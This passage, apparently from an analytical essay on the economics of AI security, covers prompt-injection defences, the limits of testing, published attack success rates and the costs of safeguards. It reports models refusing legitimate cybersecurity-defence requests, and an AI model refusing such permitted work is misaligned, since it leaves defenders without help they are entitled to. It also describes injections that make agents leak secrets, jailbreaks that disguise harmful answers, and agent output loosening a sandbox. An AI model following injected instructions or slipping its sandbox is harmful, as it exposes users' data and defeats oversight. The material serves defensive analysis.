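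These are expert judgements. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) attempts a proof. It assumes that a model processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way, that no unforgeable mark separates them, and that the same computation decides which tools to use. A word such as "send" becomes the same list of numbers whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. If the two kinds of text produce internal states that overlap at all, no method can always tell them apart. If D measures how much the two sets of states differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and both kinds of text are equally common, the best possible detector errs with probability (1 − D)/2, which is 1% at D = 0.98.

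The overlap is obvious for single words. But a model also uses a word's position and the text around it, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for the resulting states without proving it. They also exclude systems in which a separate program outside the model decides which actions to allow.

That exclusion matters because a system can be safe from a kind of attack even if the model inside it is easy to fool. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action after a model reads it. For example, an agent can fix its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss at a stated address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the address, although it can still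 alter the text of the email. In another design, an agent that collects invoices passes each file to a separate model that may answer only yes or no. A malicious file can still be mistaken for an invoice, but it can't make the agent send other files to an attacker.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) put the restriction in an ordinary program that checks each action. Labels on the data an agent handles record whether it is trustworthy and who may see it. If the agent has read an untrusted email and then tries to write to an outside address, the program checks the labels and blocks the message. With suitable policies, the system stopped every prompt injection in a standard set of tests.

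*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) goes further with a computer-checked proof. In one of its examples, Alice asks an agent to look up her account number and then summarise an email. Hidden text in the email tells the agent to open a web page whose address contains the number, which would reveal it to the page's owner. Dongol's remedy is a "fence". When the agent first reads untrusted text, a monitor permanently removes its access to every tool that an injection could use.

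He compares this agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys strangers. He proves that an attacker who can see the agent's messages, but not their exact timing, learns nothing from the real agent that the imaginary one would not also reveal. This holds no matter how easily the model is fooled about what counts as an instruction. The guarantee depends on when the fence goes up, because an agent that reads the email, then a secret, and only then loses its tools can send the secret before it loses them.

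The proof covers only leaks, not other harm that an injection might do. It also assumes that each injection triggers a single action and that the model does not use the secrets to decide when to obey. Under this defense, an agent can't reply to the email it has just read, and a monitor that blocked every action would also pass Dongol's criterion. Labels fail in another way: if a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system will treat it as the user's own words. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) attribute this point to Simon Willison in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

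Still, these designs show that present technology can rule out some classes of prompt injection. But nobody has shown how to completely protect a general-purpose agent, which reads whatever it encounters and then decides freely what to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that such agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. Firms that want the guarantee have to give up some of the agent's usefulness.

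### Why no test can establish zero

A firm that reached zero risk would have trouble confirming it, because passing a test doesn't show how its system would handle the next input. If a defence fails against one attack in every thousand, a tester who tries a thousand attacks at random has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. More tests reduce the failure rate that could go unnoticed, but no finite number of tests reduces it to zero.

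The calculation also assumes that real attacks resemble the tests, but attackers try to make theirs different. Narisetty and colleagues cite an experiment on twelve published defences, most of which had stopped almost all attacks in fixed test sets. Attackers who knew how the defences worked beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

Testers who repair what they find face the same difficulty. In the example with four attacks, suppose the tester has closed three but doesn't know how many there were. Each round now has a 75% chance of finding nothing. Five rounds in a row will find nothing 24% of the time, and the tester can't distinguish that result from having closed every attack.

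In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that no test can clear. It goes through the even numbers above 2 and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was unproved when he wrote, says there is no such number. If the conjecture is true, the program is harmless, but no amount of watching it run will show that. He ran it for a million steps and nothing happened. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below a million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

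Pérez-Acle proves that watching long enough will expose every program that opens the safe, but no machine-checkable set of rules can clear every program that doesn't. Whether a program opens the safe within a time limit can be determined, but for some programs, a checker that is always right needs about as long as the limit. Such programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Of the 2.2 million random programs he generated, 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all the unsafe ones that he could identify.

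A gatekeeper can also learn that a program is safe by reading its code instead of testing it. A program with no instruction for opening the safe will never open it. A gatekeeper that admits only programs of some simple, recognisable form keeps out every forbidden program, but also many safe ones. Dongol's theorem provides this kind of knowledge about agents. But a proof applies to a description of a system, and somebody still has to check that the running software matches the description, for example that the monitor sees every action. That takes inspection and testing, which can go wrong. So nobody can be certain that the risk is zero, just as nobody can be certain that a bridge will stand, but this kind of doubt is not evidence that the risk is large.

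### When zero costs too much

The claim about price requires only that the last step to zero cost more than the loss it would prevent. This was true of the firm that could buy perfect security for $500,000 a year, so its best choice was to buy less than perfect security. Majumdar and Chavan reach a similar result for a defender who could deter every attack but finds it cheaper to tolerate some.

The premise is false for some systems, such as the agent whose ten permissions each did more harm than good. It can also matter less if defences become cheaper. If perfect security cost the same firm only $100,000, its best spend would be $95,000, and its residual risk would drop from $62,500 to $2,500. Unlike the claims about logic, design and knowledge, the marginal rule gives a target level of risk, which changes with the price of defences. Even with a proof that it could never reach zero, the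 firm would not know whether to accept a 1% or a 40% chance of a breach.

### Three systems that seem to have no risk

Suppose a bank switches off its chatbot and deletes every copy of the weights. Nobody can then jailbreak the chatbot or steal its weights, so the bank knows that the risk from attacks on the chatbot is zero. Logic, design and lack of knowledge are no obstacle here, and the only possible objection is that the bank loses everything the chatbot was worth. If the chatbot earned $200,000 a year and exposed the bank to an expected loss of $300,000 that no cheaper measure would reduce, the bank was right to switch it off. For some systems, switching off can also harm people, since, as Amer and colleagues point out, withholding an output can mean withholding a warning.

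A sealed system keeps more of its value. A factory might, for example, sort its own bolts with an image classifier on a computer that has no network connection. Strangers can't give this classifier an input, so attacks that require them to do so are impossible. But somebody could have poisoned the training data before the computer was installed, or an employee could tamper with the system afterwards. Agents need to be sealed with particular care. Poireault reports Fogel's account of attacks in which an agent's own output changed the limits of the sandbox meant to contain it. The risk is zero only for attacks through the routes that the seal actually closes.

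Finally, imagine a village library with a model that recommends novels. Prompts that would make it misbehave surely exist, and the library has no defences, but nobody has anything to gain from an attack, so the chance of one, and therefore the expected loss, is close to zero. Every impossibility theorem in this section could apply to the model, and the library would still have no reason to spend money on security. That would change if the library let the model charge late fees to members' bank cards, because a thief could then make money from the same prompts.

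## Measuring the benefit of a defence

The village library could leave its model undefended because nobody had a reason to attack it. A firm that does attract attackers needs to know how much expected loss each defence would avoid, and a test of the defence supplies only part of the answer. The expected loss for a year is the product of four numbers:

N × s × H × V

The cost of attacks on a system is N × s × H × V, where N is the number of attempted attacks, s is the share that succeed, H is the harm that one success does, and V is the cost in dollars of one unit of that harm. For a leak, the unit might be one customer record. The marginal benefit of a defence is the cost of attacks without it minus the cost with it.

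Suppose a firm's agent answers customers' emails, and 500 emails a year contain a prompt injection. The injection works 4% of the time, each success leaks 200 customer records, and each leaked record costs the firm $50. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. A filter that lowers the success rate to 1% avoids $150,000 of that loss. If only five such emails arrived each year, the same filter would avoid $1,500, although tests would show the same drop in the success rate.

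A defence can also change the other numbers. If the firm stops the agent from looking up more than 20 records per email, injections still succeed 4% of the time, but the expected loss falls by $180,000. This limit is worth more than the filter, although a test that counts successful attacks would show no improvement. Storing card numbers in a form that thieves can't use lowers V. A defence may also lower N if attackers who keep failing lose interest.

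### What the laboratories publish

AI laboratories mostly measure s, the attack success rate. Anthropic gives detailed figures in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new Claude models. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, describes a test with 110 browser scenarios. In each scenario, the agent encounters hidden instructions while doing a task, and a program checks whether it follows them. The attacker makes ten attempts per scenario. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, across ten scenarios. With "auto mode" on, none did. Auto mode uses probes to flag text the agent reads that looks like an injected instruction, and a classifier to block dangerous actions.

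Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that the new model is in one respect more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. The table also includes browser results from Anthropic's card for Opus 5, figures for Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat took from a February 2026 card, and results for Opus 4.5 that Anthropic published in November 2025.

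| Model | Test | Success rate without added safeguards | Success rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Browser, 110 scenarios, 10 attempts at each | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
| Opus 5 | The same coding test | 90.93% of attempts | 18.21% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts at each | 3.70% of attempts | 0% |
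| Opus 4.8 | The same 129 browser scenarios | 31.5% of attempts | 0.08% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% chance of at least one success | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% of attempts | 1.4% |

Only rows that share a test are comparable. In the 129 browser scenarios, the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5, which is progress against those attacks. The same model's results can vary widely between tests. A single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a graphical interface, where the agent clicks and types on a screen, but all 200 attempts failed in a coding environment. Fable 5.1 showed the opposite pattern, with two of 2,800 attempts succeeding on a graphical interface and more than half succeeding in the harder of Anthropic's two coding tests.

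Different testers can rank the same models in opposite orders, so which model a buyer considers most resistant can depend on whose test they use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in emails, webpages and files succeeded in 3.77% of OpenAI's attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, the chance of a success within 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

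A benchmark can also change under the same name. Anthropic first reported that attackers had a 2.0% chance of beating Opus 5 within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Gray Swan then widened the benchmark from 28 scenarios to 37 and added 670 attacks, and the figure for Opus 5 rose to 4.8%. The figure for Fable 5.1 on the wider version was 1.0%.

None of these figures measures a firm's chance of suffering a breach, as TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's. Anthropic picks browser scenarios in which the agent always encounters the attack, whereas an agent at work may never open the page that contains it. Gray Swan builds its benchmark from attacks that worked on many models, so its rates apply to effective attacks and are a poor guide to the average one.

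### The same model against a better attacker

Gray Swan also has an attacking program, Shade, which refines its prompt injections by learning which ones work. Against Opus 5, it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The new version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios. A firm relying on the first result would have underestimated the stronger version's success rate by a factor of 34.

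Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test, because Shade trains on the same scenarios it then attacks and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually know less about their target, and repeated failures can expose them. The attack success rate a firm will face depends on who attacks it, which no laboratory can find out by testing the model.

Tests that use a fixed collection of known attacks, by contrast, overstate the benefit of a defence. Suppose an attack has 1,000 possible wordings, and a defence stops 990 of them. A tester who tries 100 wordings at random will find about one that works and report a success rate of 1%. An attacker who can see which attempts fail needs about 91 tries on average to find a wording that works, and can then use it every time. If the developer repairs the one failure the tester found, the success rate on those 100 wordings falls to 0%, but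 nine working wordings remain, and the attacker needs about 100 tries instead of 91.

The same problem affected the twelve published defences that Narisetty and colleagues discuss, most of which looked excellent until attackers studied them. Anthropic also warns against fixed tests, but its own browser test is close to one. Attackers developed the injections against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on later models. The clean result for Fable 5.1 with auto mode therefore comes from attacks that nobody had adapted to Fable 5.1.

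### The difference that one defence makes

The marginal benefit of a defence depends on the defences a firm already has, but published comparisons often use a different baseline. In the browser test, Fable 5.1 went from 2.64% without protection to 0% with auto mode. Anthropic ran the test in a product called Claude Cowork, where the probes are always on, so no customer has the unprotected version. A customer who switches on auto mode adds only the classifier, and the published figures don't separate its effect from that of the probes.

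The benefit of a defence also depends on the model it is used with. Auto mode lowered the attack success rate by about 31 percentage points for Opus 4.8 but by less than 4 for Opus 5, because Opus 5 already resisted most of the attacks. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 lowers the rate by almost 28 points for a firm without auto mode, but by only 0.08 points for a firm that has it. A firm that added the 31-point and 28-point reductions would conclude that its defences prevent 59 successful attacks in every 100 attempts, when only about 31 would have succeeded without either defence.

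Against the stronger version of Shade, the probes cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. That is a large gain for a firm whose attackers try once and move on. But with or without the probes, Shade succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios within its 200 attempts. The test therefore shows no benefit from the probes against an attacker who needs only one success, has 200 tries and runs no risk of discovery.

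Some published differences are too small to distinguish from chance. In the tests of November 2025, the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 fell from 8.0% to 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and to 1.4% with a newer set. Each rate is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. Even if every attempt were independent, chance could move the difference between two such rates by about 1.5 percentage points either way. The older safeguards may therefore have had no effect on this model, although the newer ones clearly worked.

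One defence can also undermine another. Anthropic uses a classifier to detect misuse in cybersecurity and pass suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the weaker Shade test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that Anthropic had sent to Fable 5.1. Shade's attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those requests and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier did not divide the requests at random, so the attacks in those 369 may have been easier to resist. Still, a safeguard against hackers who use the model seems to have made prompt injection easier, and an estimate of the safeguard's benefit should subtract that harm.

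Testers also make ordinary mistakes. Gray Swan discovered that it had labelled some tests as run without the models' step-by-step reasoning when the reasoning was turned on. Anthropic had reported that 0.39% of attempts on a graphical interface succeeded against Opus 5 without this reasoning. It reported 3.57% with the correct setting.

### What no successes in 129 scenarios can establish

With auto mode on, none of the attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. No test can establish a rate of zero, but this one does set an upper limit. If an attack would succeed in a share p of all scenarios of this kind, and the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in 129 is

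(1 − p)^129

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 2.3%. At any higher rate, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time, so 2.3% is the upper limit with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this limit. For the 110 scenarios in the newer test, the limit is about 2.7%.

Attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the attacker's ten attempts at each scenario aren't independent trials. Counting them as if they were would give 1,290 trials instead of 129 and wrongly lower the limit to about 0.23%. Without safeguards, 3.70% of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If these successes had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about 40 scenarios, but they occurred in only 11. Ten attempts at one scenario therefore provide much less information than single attempts at ten scenarios. The scenarios themselves may also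 resemble each other if the same people wrote them.

For the firm with 500 malicious emails a year, a success rate between 0 and 2.3% means an expected annual loss between $0 and $115,000. Testers would need to run about 3,000 independent scenarios with no successful attacks to lower the upper limit to 0.1%, or $5,000 a year. Even then, the limit would apply only to attacks like those tested.

With auto mode, attackers broke one of the 129 scenarios when the agent ran on Opus 4.8 and none when it ran on Opus 5. A difference of one scenario could easily be due to chance, so this test can't show which of the two protected systems is safer.

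### From one attempt to a thousand

On the first version of Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. That sounds negligible, but attempts are cheap, and one malicious webpage can reach every agent that reads it. If an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.2% chance, the probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.998^1000

or about 86%. The expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.002, which is 2.

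How the firm should calculate the expected damage depends on whether the attempts share a target. If all 1,000 attempts aim at one secret, the first success does all the damage, so the firm should multiply that damage by the 86% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt reaches a different customer's agent, each success harms a different customer, so the firm should multiply the damage per customer by 2, the expected number of successes.

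Real attempts are seldom independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had had a separate 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would have had a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, but even 200 attempts succeeded at least once only 78.6% of the time. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others. Such variation makes the 86% too high. As an extreme example, suppose attempts succeed 2% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.2%, but 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

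An attacker who learns from failed attempts will succeed more often than any such formula predicts, but a defender who notices those attempts can do a great deal to prevent this. If the firm blocks the attacker after 50 attempts, the 86% falls to about 10%, even though the model is as easy to fool as before. Tests that give the attacker 200 undisturbed attempts don't measure this benefit of monitoring.

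### What a successful attack costs

Laboratories provide much less information about H and V. Anthropic says that all the successful attacks in its browser test of Fable 5.1 were in low-severity scenarios, but it doesn't quantify the severity. A firm that wants a figure has to estimate it from its own history, surveys or comparisons between firms.

A firm's own history is usually too short to show whether a defence works. In the worked example, the firm at its best level of spending suffers a breach about once in six years, so ten years without one would be weak evidence. Pooling data from many firms helps less than one might hope. Suppose a filter halves the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 5%, and a researcher compares 100 firms that have it with 100 that don't. On average, the firms with the filter will suffer five breaches a year and the others ten. But these counts vary by chance,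 and in roughly one year out of ten the firms with the filter will suffer at least as many breaches as the others.

Surveys have a different problem, because a few answers can determine the result. Suppose 1,000 firms are asked about their losses from attacks on their AI systems, and 990 report no loss, nine report $10,000 each, and one reports $5 million. A researcher who scales these answers up to an economy of a million firms would estimate losses of about $5.1 billion, with 98% of that coming from one respondent. If that respondent typed an extra zero, the estimate should be about $0.6 billion. Such errors tend to raise the total rather than cancel out, because a firm that lost nothing can enter $1 million by accident but can't enter minus $1 million.

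Dropping the largest answer is no solution if it happens to be true, since rare large losses may be most of what a defence prevents. The median is robust against mistakes, but here it is zero, and expected loss requires the average. (For some catastrophes there may be no stable average to find.)

Other errors make losses look too small. A firm can report only the attacks it has noticed, and an agent that obeys a hidden instruction can still give its user a normal answer. The record of the agent's actions may show what happened, but these records are long and few people read them. The attacks that firms do notice are probably a biased sample, because an attacker has to reveal the attack to demand a ransom but can copy a customer list in secret.

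Undetected attacks can also make a good defence look harmful. Suppose 20 attacks a year succeed against a firm and its staff notice five. The firm installs monitoring, which cuts the successful attacks to ten and helps staff notice eight of them. Successful attacks have halved, but the number staff notice has risen by 60%. An estimate of N has the same weakness, because a firm that buys a better detector will count more attempts.

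Comparisons between firms are biased because firms with a lot to lose buy more protection and also attract more attackers. In the following invented figures, a control halves the chance of a breach for both large and small firms.

| Firms | With the control | Breaches | Without the control | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Small | 50 | 1 (2%) | 350 | 14 (4%) |
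| All | 130 | 17 (13%) | 370 | 22 (6%) |

Taken together, the firms with the control suffer breaches more than twice as often as the firms without it. A researcher who knows each firm's size can correct for this by comparing large firms with large firms and small with small. But attackers may also choose targets by how valuable the data looks or how well known the firm is, which the researcher may be unable to measure. A firm can avoid this bias by switching on a filter for a random half of its agents and comparing the halves, though successful attacks may still be too rare for the comparison to give a clear answer quickly.

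Even when an incident is well documented, the financial loss can be hard to estimate. Invoices show the legal fees and the cost of notifying customers, but customers who leave seldom explain why, and somebody has to guess how many would have left anyway. The $50 per record in the email example would be one of the less certain numbers in a real calculation.

### From test scores to expected losses

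Because records are poor, some researchers ask experts to fill the gaps. Most of this work concerns criminals who use AI to attack other people's computers, not attacks on the AI system itself. It is still relevant to the benefit of a defence, because one reason to defend a model against jailbreaks is to prevent such misuse.

The most detailed attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The researchers estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm results. These four quantities correspond closely to the chain above, where N combines the number of attackers and how often they attack. The researchers hope the estimates will help developers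 make decisions about releasing models and help policymakers set limits on risk. They note that similar aims led the nuclear power industry to move from verbal descriptions of risk to numbers.

Human judgement links test scores to these quantities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how Murray and colleagues obtained these judgements in an earlier study. They showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult benchmark tasks that a language model could solve. For each level of ability, they asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. The experts' answers convert a benchmark score into a probability. For the nine newer risk models, the researchers used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see how the others answered and revise their own. They also used language models to simulate experts.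 Simulated experts are inexpensive, but a hundred of them may share one model's mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) surveys other attempts. One team used more than 12,000 real incidents to build typical attack scenarios, and asked experts which steps take at least 10% of an attacker's resources. Reducing the resources those steps take would help attackers most. A framework by Barrett and colleagues comes closest to what the marginal rule requires, because it combines evidence about threats and about how well safeguards work to estimate the remaining risk.

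Estimates of this kind have wide margins of error, partly because errors multiply. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts believe that each has a 60% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time. But if the true chance for each step could be between 50% and 70%, the attack's chance of success could be between 3% and 17%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* makes the general point that nobody can be very confident of the final number without being very confident of every estimate used to calculate it.

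The full chain adds more uncertainty. If N, s, H and V could each be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, some will partly cancel and the expected loss will be uncertain by a factor of about nine. If all four err in the same direction, the factor is 81. The firm in the worked example believed that its expected loss without security was $1 million a year. If the true loss could be nine times lower or higher, its best spend could be anything from about $5,000 to $849,000. An error of a factor of two was a mild problem on this curve, but an error of a factor of nine is more serious. If the firm spends $216,000 as originally planned and the true loss is nine times lower, it wastes about $140,000 a year. If the true loss is nine times higher, its expected cost is about $1.26 million a year more than necessary.

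Laboratories don't generally make decisions by this sort of calculation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data about its models' dangerous abilities but then judges by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. He thinks the decisions usually turn out well, but he wants the company to explain what score would have led to a different decision.

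A firm can sometimes decide without a precise estimate. One method in the survey sorts risks into broad bands, such as $100,000 to $1 million. If a defence would prevent a loss in that band and costs $20,000, the firm should buy it wherever in the band the loss falls. If the defence costs $300,000, the band is too wide to settle the decision, and better measurement might be worth paying for.

The firm can also use the filter's price to calculate how many attacks would justify buying it. In the email example, the filter lowers the chance that an injection succeeds by three percentage points, and each success costs $10,000, so the filter saves an average of $300 per malicious email. If it costs $30,000 a year, it pays for itself when more than 100 such emails arrive annually. The firm only needs to know whether the number is above 100, not whether it is 400 or 600. It also needs to check that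 the $30,000 includes the cost of false refusals.

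## Measuring the cost of a defence

The $30,000 price of a filter is only part of its cost. The table lists the costs to include when applying the marginal rule.

| Cost | How to measure it | Who mostly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Extra computing per request, on a sample of real traffic | The provider |
| Staff | Hours spent building, testing and reviewing alerts | The provider |
| Delay | Extra seconds per request, times the value of a user's time | Users |
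| Lost accuracy | Error rate on ordinary inputs, with and without the defence | Users |
| False refusals | Share of legitimate requests blocked, times the loss from each | Users |
| Tasks an agent can no longer do | Share of a fixed set of tasks completed, with and without the defence | Users |
| Late release | Months of delay, times the monthly value of the new model | Users and the provider |
| Lost outside scrutiny | No good measure exists | Anyone a hidden flaw would harm |

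No security budget includes users' losses, though they can easily be the largest cost of a defence. Suppose a provider answers a million requests a day and spends a cent on computing for each, or $10,000 a day. It adds a defence that needs 23.7% more computing and wrongly refuses 0.38% of requests (both figures are from a system Anthropic tested in 2025). The provider then spends an extra $2,370 a day on computing, and 3,800 requests a day are wrongly refused. If each refusal wastes five minutes of a user's time, and that time is worth $30 an hour, users lose $9,500 a day.

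The provider notices this loss only if customers complain or leave. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that users of a company that routes requests between AI models wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards intervened so often.

### Two generations of classifiers

The 2025 figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper's classifiers are separate language models that read a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block those that would help someone make, for example, a chemical weapon. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

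An early prototype was very hard to jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, the researchers used smaller classifiers, reset the blocking thresholds and expanded the list of harmless subjects. In a test on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, the new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real increase.

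The cost also depends on how many subjects the classifiers cover. The 0.38-point figure is for chemical weapons alone. The same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% with a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic also paid $95,000 in bounties to outside attackers, who spent an estimated 4,720 hours testing the prototype. That is about $20 an hour, which is cheap because Anthropic paid only for jailbreaks that worked.

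The bounty programme also illustrates the value of outside scrutiny. One attacker's report revealed that Anthropic had installed the system incorrectly, so that users could receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues leave some details of their method out of the paper to protect the system, which makes attacks harder but also means that fewer outsiders can find such mistakes.

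Later attackers beat these classifiers by disguising the model's answers, for instance by having it call chemicals "food flavorings". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tests three new designs. The first, an "exchange classifier", reads each answer together with the question and needs 50% more computing than the old system. The second adds a classifier that needs less computing, which screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. The third uses a linear probe for this screening. The probe takes a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computing.

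| System | Computing, relative to the old system | Serious vulnerabilities found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the fall in extra computing. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run one of Anthropic's models. At that rate, the provider with a million requests a day would pay $100 a day for the defence instead of $2,370.

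In the paper's own comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, though the final system refused more than either of the two designs before it. The 0.050% includes any real attacks the system caught, so the rate of false refusals is at most that. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these figures come from different measurements.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break rests on few cases. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 1 in 198,000 attempts on the final system. If the two were equally easy to break, chance alone would favour the final system by at least this much about 15% of the time. The final system is probably at least as secure as the old one, and it uses a small fraction of the computation.

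### Who gets refused

An average refusal rate can hide much higher rates for a few people. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, when answers too vague to use are counted as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for hardening a system against attack, 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for reading logs.

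Students who said they were authorised were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). They may have mentioned it mostly when asking for something sensitive, but the statement itself also seems to have made the models more likely to refuse. Removing it from the same requests lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%.

Those models are old, but the problem with averages remains. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from someone hardening a system, and a filter refuses 43.8% of these and nothing else. The average refusal rate would be 0.044%, lower than that of Anthropic's final system, yet the filter would be almost useless to defenders. Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can switch to a model without safeguards, while defenders often have to use the one their employer allows.

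A published test can also leave out the defence that causes most of the refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, on its chat service, refused 0.34% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Anthropic ran this test without the classifiers that protect the model in normal use, so the figure excludes any harmless requests they would block.

### The cost of waiting for a better filter

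When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them, so the loss from a mistaken flag was the difference between the two models' answers. Anthropic said it had set the safeguards conservatively so it could release the model safely and quickly, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An update in August cut the switches to Opus 4.8 caused by biology questions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

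In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argues that critics of the strict settings should compare them with having Opus answer everything, because Anthropic would not have released the new model without those settings. If Anthropic had waited for the August update, users would have had Opus in every session for about two months, instead of in fewer than one in 20. This is a good argument for releasing the model in June, but it doesn't show that the threshold was right, because Anthropic could have released the model then with a slightly looser one.

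### Tasks that a safer agent can't do

The designs that keep untrusted text from directing an agent also reduce the number of tasks it completes. Researchers can measure this reduction by giving the same tasks to a protected and an unprotected agent. The best-known example is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). One model writes a plan using only the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, a reduction of about one-twelfth.

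If a firm's agent handles 50,000 tasks a year and the firm pays a person $4 to do each one that fails, the seven lost percentage points cost it $14,000 a year. That would be a good price for the firm in the earlier example, which expected to lose $200,000 a year to malicious emails.

But the firm's tasks may differ from those in the test, so the firm needs to run the comparison on its own work. Under Dongol's fence, an agent can't reply to an email it has just read. This might have little effect on an agent that mostly summarises documents, but an agent that answers customers' emails couldn't do its job.

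### Accuracy and robustness in image classifiers

Researchers first studied this kind of trade-off in image classifiers. An ordinary classifier relies on any pattern that helps it predict the right label, including faint ones that an attacker can change without a person noticing. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore many of these faint patterns, but they also contain real information, so it loses some accuracy on normal images. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same problem in antivirus software, where hardening a detector against deception makes it worse at recognising new malware.

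The trade-off has eased but not disappeared. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a classifier that, under attack, correctly labelled 74% of a standard set of small images, three percentage points above the previous record. Ordinary classifiers correctly label nearly 100% of the same images when the images are unaltered.

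### Does marginal cost rise?

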